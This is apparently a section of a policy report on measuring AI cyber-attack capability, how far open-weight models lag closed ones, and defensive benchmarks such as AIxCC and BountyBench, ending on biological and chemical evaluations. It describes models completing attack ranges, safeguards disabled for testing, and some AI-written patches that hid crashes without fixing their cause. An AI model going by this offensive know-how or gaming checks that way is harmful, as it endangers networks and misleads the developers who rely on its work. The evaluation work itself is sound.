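Models also began to complete whole attacks in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview was the first to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished the range in 2 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 in AISI's later testing. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. AISI pointed out that this improvement came without the release of a new model.

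Ten attempts is a small sample, so the later rise from 3 to 6 successes could be luck. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and one that succeeds 6 times in 10 could have a rate of about 26 to 88 per cent. The first completion is firmer evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had managed one.

A joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department, soon counted four publicly released closed models that had solved The Last Ones (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most reliable did so in 7 of 10 attempts.

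Meanwhile, models were nearing the maximum score on tests of single skills. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at all of the individual network-attack tasks, while Sol succeeded at 94 per cent. In finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 85 per cent.

Small differences like these can become very large over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 85 per cent of the time would finish about 4 per cent of attacks, and a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would finish about 82 per cent. Real models can retry a failed step, so the effect is weaker in practice, but it helps explain how results on whole networks can rise sharply while scores on single tasks rise slowly.

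A perfect score can also make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39 per cent on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. The model may have seen some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder.

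### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no weakness deliberately planted for the model to find. Its defences include software that guards each machine, signed or encrypted internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with no login details for the company's systems. It has to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in the research department.

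GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12, and an unrelated technical fault cut the other short. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

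With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate is very probably above 78 per cent. No model has been nearly as reliable on The Last Ones, an easier range.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt, so the perfect scores cannot simply mean that the new range was easy. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

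AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses about the network's defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges.

Even apart from the disabled safeguards, there are several reasons why a real company might be harder to attack than Zero Energy:

- Nobody was watching the network. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them.
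- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, as if an earlier attack had already given them a foothold.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. This may have mattered in a test whose goal was to steal such a secret.

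The range was also small and had no cloud services or real users. An attacker had fewer systems to search but also fewer ways in, so it is hard to say whether this made the task easier.

The router mistake weakens the claim that the models can break into a hardened network from outside. It does little to explain the difference between the models, since Sol faced the same range and still failed. In the next version, AISI plans to test the two parts of the problem separately, starting one test outside the network and the other inside.

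The lack of human defenders is probably the most important limitation. A 15-hour run gives an alert security team a long time to notice the attack. In its September tests, Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion (avoiding detection). GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although Astra was ahead in other skills. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy therefore gives good evidence that these models can get through well-configured defences, but very little about whether they can do so unnoticed.

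The lack of internet access may also have held the models back, and AISI expects that better agent software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. AISI describes the results as a floor for the models' abilities. It has revised its forecasts upwards several times in 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The Astra models run on OpenAI's computers, where the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. These controls don't apply to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and the safeguards trained into such a model are often easy to remove. How soon attack capabilities spread therefore depends heavily on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

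AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding the closed model with the most similar results to the open one, and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method in July 2026 to two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 puzzles, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

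GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the puzzles as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, from February, a delay of 4 months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the same puzzles. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a delay of nearly 7 months. AISI's published figure of 4 to 7 months thus combines results from two kinds of test. AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them and cannot always tell why a model got stuck.

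The earlier figure of 6 to 10 months comes from unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research's work gives some independent support for the newer figure. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of its findings, puts GLM-5, an earlier model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

AISI may have slightly overestimated the delay, since it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. The open models were also cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus.

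The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, that same month. AISI and CAISI assessed it together before Moonshot published the weights. The table compares its results on The Last Ones with those of other models, all with a limit of 100 million tokens.

| Model | Released or announced | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
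| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (closed) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3's delay depends on whether it is measured by the model's average result or by its one complete attack. Its average is close to that of Opus 4.6, a model five months older, but it completed the whole attack once, about three months after the first closed model did. The average is the better guide to a model's general level, but an attacker who can retry many times may care more about the occasional success. If the true success rate is one in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

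The best American models were still well ahead, averaging 28.5 steps. Their lead was larger in writing exploits, where they averaged 76 per cent on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The most serious result on that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none, even though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

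The frontier moves so fast that a delay of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. A model six months behind has 59 per cent of the frontier's horizon if horizons double every 8 months, and 41 per cent if they double every 4.7 months. Open models could therefore fall further behind in ability even if the delay in months stayed constant.

AISI warned in July that its figures could not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that one had by December. It found that Moonshot's next model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was at the closed frontier in June 2026 and is modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and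 five months after it released Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held.

The comparison used three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. In one, Doing Life, every machine has up-to-date software and real-time antivirus protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this range in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, as AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. That is too few attempts to show which model is better or to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. Neither model completed the Zero Energy range. AISI had to disable safeguards on Mythos 5, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing when tested as Moonshot offers it to customers. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber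 Tests*.

Moonshot says it tried to limit the danger by reducing the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model still matched Mythos 5 on the ranges. One possible reason is that attacking a small network depends less on writing new exploits than on stealing login details and moving between machines. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing skill back in.

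### The adaptation buffer

The delay gives society time to prepare. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that a new capability first appears in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap and widely available, so governments and companies should use the interval to strengthen their defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which models exist and who can use them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, so society must also reduce the harm a widely available capability can do.

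AISI likewise describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. These defenders have less time than the full gap, because nobody can act on a capability until someone has measured it.

Suppose a closed model comes out with a new attack capability, and open-weight models gain the same capability six months later. If testers need a month to evaluate the closed model and publish the result, defenders have five months left. If software makers then take a month to write fixes and their customers take three months to install them, the customers finish a month before the open-weight models catch up. If the gap were four months instead of six, they would finish a month too late. Testing the closed model before its release could save the month spent on testing.

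Defenders can lose months of warning before a test result is published. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, and published the result on 1 December. But the older GPT-6 Astra could also solve the range, and Irregular was already assessing that model in September. If open-weight models still follow 4 to 7 months behind, counting from September, they will reach this level between January and April 2027. Defenders who first learned of the capability on 1 December would then have between one and five months to prepare.

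Distillation is one of several things that could shorten the buffer. A developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, and so gains some of that model's skill without repeating all the work. Distillation may help less with hacking than with other skills, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. That would make sense if the stronger models refused to write exploits, because there would be few answers to copy. The buffer would then depend partly on how well closed models' safeguards work.

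Someone who stole a closed model's weights would have its full capability immediately, without waiting for open-weight models to catch up, and could remove its safeguards. Measurements of open-weight models would not reveal the theft.

Attackers can also make up for an older model by using more tokens. In Lyptus Research's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task. When the testers reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. At the doubling rate Lyptus measured, that increase equals about ten months of model progress. Part of the gain must come from the second attempt, and an open-weight model might benefit less. Even so, a buffer calculated from tests with low token limits could already be over for an attacker who uses far more tokens.

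For other attackers, the buffer may last longer than the release dates suggest, because few criminals could run Kimi K3 at home. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, more than 40 times what a high-end consumer graphics card holds. But criminals could rent suitable computers, or pay for access to the model, as customers could with Kimi K3.1 Pro from late October, before Moonshot had released its weights.

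Attackers' skill also matters, although less than it did when novices had only chatbots to help them. The Last Ones gives the model access to the network, but a real criminal still has to choose a victim, get in and turn the stolen data into money. An experienced ransomware gang already knows how to do this and could use a new open-weight model within days, while a beginner might need months to learn these steps.

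## How can the benefit to defenders be measured?

A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders have more left to do afterwards. An attacker can use a working exploit at once, while a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch (a change to the program that removes the flaw) without breaking anything else, and get users to install it. A high attack score shows at most that a model can help defenders find flaws. To measure the benefit to defenders, testers also have to look at the later steps.

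### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Installing a repair is often the slowest step. Hospital systems take an average of 471 days to do it, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the University of California and Stanford.

The following example uses that figure, with invented numbers for everything else. Without AI, attackers and defenders each need 60 days to find a certain flaw. Attackers then need 15 days to write an exploit, and defenders need 15 days to confirm the flaw and write a patch. A model cuts each side's 75 days to one. A hospital's exposure is

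days exposed = max(0, D − A)

where D is the number of days until the hospital has installed the patch and A is the number of days until attackers have a working exploit, both counted from the day the search begins.

| Who uses the model | D | A | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 546 | 75 | 471 |
| Both sides | 472 | 1 | 471 |
| Defenders only | 472 | 75 | 397 |
| Attackers only | 546 | 1 | 545 |

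When both sides use the model, the hospital is exposed for as long as before, even though each side does its own work 75 times faster. Cutting installation to 30 days would help far more, reducing the exposure to 30 days. The row for defenders only is somewhat optimistic, because attackers can learn about the flaw from a published patch and attack anyone who has not installed the patch.

Each step needs its own measurement. To test how well a model finds flaws, testers can plant some in a program and count how many the model finds and how many false reports it makes. To test how well it confirms flaws, they can give it a mixture of true and false reports and see whether it can tell them apart. A patch has to compile, stop the exploit and leave the program's other functions working, and automated tests can partly check this. The natural measure of installation is the number of days until a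 given share of users have the patch. Guo and colleagues found benchmarks for several kinds of defensive work but none for deploying repairs.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest competition in automated defence, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that language models could not have memorised them, and modelled them on old ones. In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with a budget of up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language-model use.

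Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that the organisers based the scores on how much of a developer's time each kind of submission would save:

- A working patch earned 3 to 6 points.
- An input that proved a flaw existed, for example by crashing the program, earned 1 to 2 points.
- A correct judgement on whether a warning from a code scanner was real earned 0.5 to 1 point.
- A bundle that linked findings about the same flaw earned up to 7 points, or lost up to 7 if it linked them wrongly.

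Quick submissions scored more than late ones, and inaccurate teams lost part of their score. A team lost 6 per cent of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and 13 per cent if 60 per cent were wrong. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − a)^4, where a is the share of submissions that were right. The rule encouraged teams to experiment, but it was lenient by the standards of ordinary software maintenance, where someone has to read every wrong patch. Even so, Theori missed second place because of it, as fewer than a third of its patches were correct.

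In the semifinal of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2024, the competing systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 (DARPA, 2024). In the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 and patched 43. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports this as a rise from 37 to 86 per cent found and from 25 to 68 per cent patched. Better models can't account for all of the improvement, because the teams had another year to build their systems and the organisers changed the rules. In the semifinal, a patch counted only if the team had first proved the flaw itself, which held back systems that were good at patching but poor at finding.

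Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a judgement on a scanner warning, so this is not the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. The $8,300 figure overestimates what one defender would pay, because seven teams were working on the same flaws.

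Zhang and colleagues tested how much of this work needed AI. They ran the same programs through fuzzers, older tools that feed a program huge numbers of inputs until one makes it fail. The fuzzers, which used no language model, found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found three-quarters of the flaws in C programs but only 17 per cent of those in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, mostly in challenges that showed them which lines of code had recently changed. These 22 are a better measure of what AI added than the 54 flaws the finalists found in total.

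The scores also reflect how reliably the teams' systems worked over a long run. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is why two leading systems stopped scoring partway through. They estimate that a system that reliably applied ordinary techniques would have finished in the top three.

#### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

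The most important finding for defenders is that many patches that pass automated checks are still wrong. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws from the competition to two ordinary patching tools, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a simple research agent, and had experts read every patch that passed the automated checks. The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 per cent) and 26 of the research agent's 57 (46 per cent). Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause. One produced the wrong colours at the edges of images, and another stopped memory from being released. The two most accurate of the high-scoring finalists did better, but about 16 and 21 per cent of their patches were wrong.

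Running the two tools cost $120 and $222 in model fees, while checking each tool's patches took a person-week of expert time. Model fees alone therefore overstate how much defenders save from cheaper patches, because people still have to check them. The models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but an automated test alone would not show whether they do.

Confirming reports was hard too. The organisers sent out 13 scanner warnings, eight of them real. The two systems that used a language model to judge all the warnings got ten and nine right, compared with the eight a system would have got right by calling every warning real.

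### Attack and defence on the same systems

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares how well AI systems attack and defend, whereas AIxCC did not measure how well its systems could attack. It uses 25 real software systems with 40 known flaws, for which companies had paid bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of between $10 and $30,485. Andy Zhang, the first author, had earlier led the work on the Cybench puzzles.

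An AI agent has up to three attempts at each of three tasks. In the *detect* task, it has to find a flaw without being told where to look, then write an exploit for it. The testers run the exploit on the current version of the program and on repaired versions, and the agent succeeds if the exploit works on the current version and fails on a repaired one. This shows which flaw the agent found. In the *exploit* task, the agent gets a description of one flaw and has to carry out a specified attack. In the *patch* task, it gets a description of the flaw and has to change the code so that a known exploit fails while the program's other functions keep working.

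| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| The testers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| The testers' own agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |

o3 looks much better at defence than at attack when it runs in OpenAI's software, but equally weak at both when it runs in the testers' own agent. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex CLI and Claude Code do well at patching because their makers designed them for editing code. The measured balance between attack and defence therefore depends partly on the software around the model, and an index that switched software between releases could show a shift that the models did not cause.

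Pricing the results in dollars accounts for how much each flaw matters, which a success rate does not. Codex CLI with o3 repaired flaws worth $14,152 for about $45 in model fees, and detected flaws worth $3,720 for about $123. No agent's total reached the largest bounty, $30,485, so none earned it. An agent with a 90 per cent success rate can still miss the most important flaw. The dollar values cover only defensive work, because nobody pays a bounty for the damage an exploit could do.

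The patching scores are probably too high, because an agent only had to block the exploit that the testers had written. Given what the experts found in the AIxCC patches, some of the agents' patches would probably fail a closer review.

#### Results from 2026

The BountyBench results are from the first half of 2025. A similar test from February 2026 found the opposite pattern, with agents doing worse at finding and patching flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) covers 117 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that often hold money. The best model, GPT-5.3-Codex, exploited 71.0 per cent, up from 33.3 per cent for GPT-5 about six months earlier.

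OpenAI's explanation is that an attacking agent has a clear goal and can keep trying until it has drained the funds. Agents searching for flaws sometimes stopped after finding one, although a defender needs to find them all. OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether an extra flaw reported by an agent is real, so the test can't measure false alarms, which are one of the main burdens on defenders.

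*CyberBench* (2026), from the private evaluation company Vals AI, tests current models on both triggering software flaws and patching them. Its 60 triggering tasks and 56 patching tasks come from real open-source programs. To check a patch, Vals AI compares the patched program's behaviour with that of the version the maintainers fixed, using inputs the model has not seen. This should catch some wrong patches that a simple exploit test would miss.

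On 5 November 2026, Meta's Wonder had the best overall score, 80.4 per cent, at $3.66 per task. The open-weight Kimi K3 scored 75.2 per cent, and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4 per cent at 5 cents per task. With so few tasks, a difference of five percentage points could be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, it is small, and a defender with little money could get most of the benefit. The tasks are mainly memory errors that make programs crash, so the results don't apply to other work such as securing a website or monitoring a network.

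GPT-6 Astra scored only 41.1 per cent, although it solved AISI's hardest cyber range. This is probably because Vals AI counts refusals as failures. Astra's runs lasted about four minutes, compared with twelve for GPT-6 Sol, which suggests that it was refusing tasks. Counting refusals as failures makes sense when measuring defensive benefit, because a model that refuses to help defenders is no use to them, but it would be a mistake when measuring attack capability. An index needs scores with and without refusals to show both.

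### Spotting and investigating attacks

Defenders also have to notice attacks in progress. Large organisations run security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts (triage) and work out what happened in the serious cases (investigation). This work is at least as important as patching, because many attackers get in with stolen passwords rather than by exploiting a software flaw.

Tests of the benefit to defenders are weaker. Guo and colleagues found many datasets for recognising malicious software and network intrusions, but criticised the quality of the data and the lack of unfamiliar attacks. AI models already score very highly on these datasets, which leaves little room to measure progress. In 2025, the review found no public benchmark for root-cause analysis, which means tracing a problem back to its origin. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*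 (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) still listed root-cause analysis as a gap in February 2026.

A good triage test would have to reflect how rare real attacks are. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 alerts are real attacks and that a model judges 99 per cent of both real and false alerts correctly. It will pass on about 110 alerts to the analysts, and about 100 of these will be false alarms. The model is still useful because the analysts have far less to read, but if it shut down machines automatically, about ten in eleven shutdowns would be mistakes. A test with equal numbers of real and false alerts would show the same 99 per cent accuracy without revealing this high share of false alarms. For investigations, testers could measure how long an analyst takes to reach a correct account of an attack with and without the model.

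The available evidence on security staff at work is old and mixed. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Microsoft's finding that Security Copilot, which Microsoft sells, made security staff faster and more accurate. It also cites a July 2024 pilot study by the US cyber security agency CISA on AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Analysts in that study sometimes took a long time to learn the tools and gained almost nothing from them.

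### Flaws found in the field

Reports from outside the laboratory mostly give the number of flaws found. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, told a committee of the US Congress in June 2026 that this record had been growing for nearly two years, and argued that the abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). His examples began in the summer of 2024, when an AIxCC system found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. In 2025, Berkeley researchers found 15 zero-days with the frontier models of the time, and Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found about 20 in widely used open-source software. In March 2026, Mozilla described its work with Anthropic to make the Firefox browser more secure.

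The cases are incomplete evidence of defenders' gains. The number of flaws found depends on how many programs people searched and how much they spent, and does not measure how many users are safer. Suppose a project finds 100 flaws, developers repair 50, and half of the users have installed each repair after a month. By then the project has removed only a quarter of the danger that the count of 100 suggests.

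AIxCC is one of the few sources of separate figures for finding and repairing flaws. Besides the planted flaws, the finalists found real ones. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025 and said that teams had supplied 11 patches. CyberScoop reported that all 11 were for Java programs and that the systems patched none of the six real flaws in C programs. A later analysis by Zhang, Park and colleagues counts 25 real flaws and 12 patches. The systems patched 80 per cent of the planted flaws they found, but a smaller share of the real ones by either count. Neither count covers how many users installed the patches.

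Like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is meant to give defenders a head start by offering advanced cyber capabilities to trusted security professionals. Such programmes correspond to the defenders-only row in the hospital example, and their benefit depends on how many repairs users install before attackers catch up. Companies have more often published what they put in than what resulted, such as the $10 million in credits for cyber defence that OpenAI committed in February 2026. The record number of patches that software makers issued by September is better evidence, although some of the increase may have come from more searching with older tools.

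The organisers of such a programme could measure its benefit by recording when someone found each flaw, when the developer confirmed it, when a patch came out, how quickly users installed the patch, and whether anyone had exploited the flaw first. They could then compare these records with similar ones for flaws found without AI to see whether the programme had sped up any of these steps.

### Who gains more?

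Researchers disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Most accept that models can help both, and they differ about what limits each side.

Guo and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term. Nearly every defensive skill is also useful in attack. For example, software that installs patches automatically could also install malware. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools, because a failed attack does them little harm and they can try again, whereas a defender who installs a faulty patch may shut down a hospital's systems. In the longer term, they think the balance could shift towards defenders, who might get early access to new models, automate their repairs and use mathematical proofs to build software without certain kinds of flaw. Their short-term judgement depends on the assumption that checking and installing repairs will remain slow and need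 people.

Withers judged in September 2025 that AI was helping defenders slightly more than attackers, by letting them watch large networks constantly and respond at the speed of automated attacks. He warned that the advantage could shift to attackers. Older security software costs almost nothing to run, but users of the best AI models pay for every token. If searching one part of a network thoroughly costs $1,000, a company whose network has 1,000 parts would need $1 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just ten for $10,000. Withers also worried that fully automated attacks would leave people no time to respond, and that unreliable models harm careful defenders more than reckless attackers.

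The cost argument depends on the assumption that spending more on a search keeps turning up more flaws. AISI's finding that attack performance keeps improving with larger token budgets supports this assumption. But falling prices weaken the argument. Withers himself notes that the price of any given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year, and the 5-cent results on CyberBench are consistent with that. Shared software also weakens the argument, because many companies use the same open-source code and a single search can protect all of them.

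Others expect defenders to gain the advantage if they find the flaws before attackers do. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that the AIxCC systems would give defenders "a much-needed edge". Meserole calls early access for defenders one of the most effective responses to AI-enabled attacks. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders must build attacking agents, use them only in closely supervised test environments, and train purely defensive agents on what they learn. They expect attackers to develop such agents regardless of safeguards on commercial models, and do not think defenders will win automatically.

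This strategy works best if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. Suppose defenders have repaired 90 per cent of the flaws that a good model can find, and an attacker then finds ten. If the attacker's ten are a random sample of those flaws, the chance that at least one is still unrepaired is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If both sides' tools find the same flaws in the same order, the chance is close to zero. Guo and colleagues suggest that randomness in AI models may lead the two sides to different flaws, which would favour attackers. Testers could check this by running the same model many times on one program and counting how often it finds the same flaws.

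### Letting attackers and defenders meet

A more direct way to measure the balance is to have one AI agent attack a system while another defends it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a contest of this kind called RvB, for red team versus blue team. The red team attacks and the blue team defends the same system over repeated rounds, so the defender can learn from the attacks what to repair. The researchers report that this makes successful repairs more likely. RvB is mainly a way to strengthen systems, but testers could use the same setup to compare generations of models.

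They would need to test each attacker against each defender. The invented figures below are the percentages of attacks that succeed.

| | Older model defends | Newer model defends |
|---|---|---|
| Older model attacks | 40% | 15% |
| Newer model attacks | 70% | 45% |

A test that upgraded only the attacker would show the attack success rate rising from 40 to 70 per cent. When both sides upgrade, it rises only to 45 per cent, so the defender's upgrade prevents most of the increase. An organisation still using the older model for defence would face the full 70 per cent, so the table also shows the risk of delaying an upgrade. Testers would also have to check that the defended system still worked, because a defender could stop every attack by switching the system off.

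### What an index of both sides would need

A published index could follow these measurements from one generation of models to the next. To be a fair guide to the balance, it would need:

- **The same conditions for both sides.** Attackers and defenders would work on the same systems with equal budgets, and testers would report any changes to the agent software.
- **A count of mistakes.** Scores would include false alarms, and experts would read a sample of the patches that passed the automated checks.
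- **A comparison without AI.** Fuzzers and other existing tools would show how much the models added.
- **Continuity.** Testers would rerun older models whenever they changed the tasks. Vals AI warns that scores on the current version of CyberBench are not directly comparable with those on the previous one.
- **Figures from real use.** The time that users take to install repairs would appear next to the test scores, because no laboratory test can supply it.

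The Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory at the University of California, Berkeley, is an attempt to track both attack and defence in one place. Guo and colleagues, several of whom work at Berkeley, argue for this kind of continuous monitoring, with benchmarks for each stage of attack and defence and regular updates as new attacks appear. An observatory that gathers existing benchmarks can cover only what those benchmarks measure, and the review by Guo and colleagues found few for writing repairs.

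Scores from separate benchmarks are also hard to compare. Zhuo and colleagues listed the best results as of February 2026. Agents triggered 28.9 per cent of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark. They repaired 22.3 per cent of the security flaws in SEC-bench, but 78.8 per cent of the mostly ordinary programming errors in SWE-bench Verified. An index built from these figures would put defence slightly behind attack or far ahead of it, depending on which repair benchmark it used.

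## How does the measurement differ for biological, chemical and influence threats?

A model can carry out an attack in a cyber range without hurting anyone, but nobody can safely make a biological weapon to test whether a model's help was good enough. Testers instead measure the knowledge and skills a weapon maker would need, most of which vaccine researchers need too.

Success in biology also depends on hands-on skill. An exploit that works on a tester's computer will usually work on an identical one elsewhere, but correct laboratory instructions are little use to someone who keeps contaminating the samples. Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for know-how that is hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

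Real attempts are also too rare to check a forecast against. In September 2026 Anthropic published evidence of possible misuse of its models for biological weapons, and said that no company had publicly shared such evidence before (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). It described five cases, all involving scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). In one, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to give a virus more dangerous properties (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*). A scientist with no intention of making weapons could have written that application. Because the systems blocked the request, nobody learned how much the model would have helped.

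### Questions and troubleshooting

As with hacking, the cheapest test is an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with a set of statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used this test, with 4 to 10 statements per question, and others like it. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right once in 16 attempts and a ten-statement question right once in 1,024. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities.

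AISI tests models on its private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each in biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in 2024, and by late 2025 the best exceeded their score by up to 60 per cent. AISI also asks models to write protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and grades them from 1 to 10 for feasibility. A score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI checked some of them in a laboratory. The best models did up to 90 per cent better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments.

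OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data. OpenAI built them because existing tests rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations.

Early warning requires testing every new model, and question sets are cheap to rerun. But METR (2026) points out that these tests were most useful while models did worse than experts, because a low score helped a company rule out a danger. A high score does not show that the danger exists, because a person may still be unable to turn the answers into a working experiment.

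### OpenAI's early warning study

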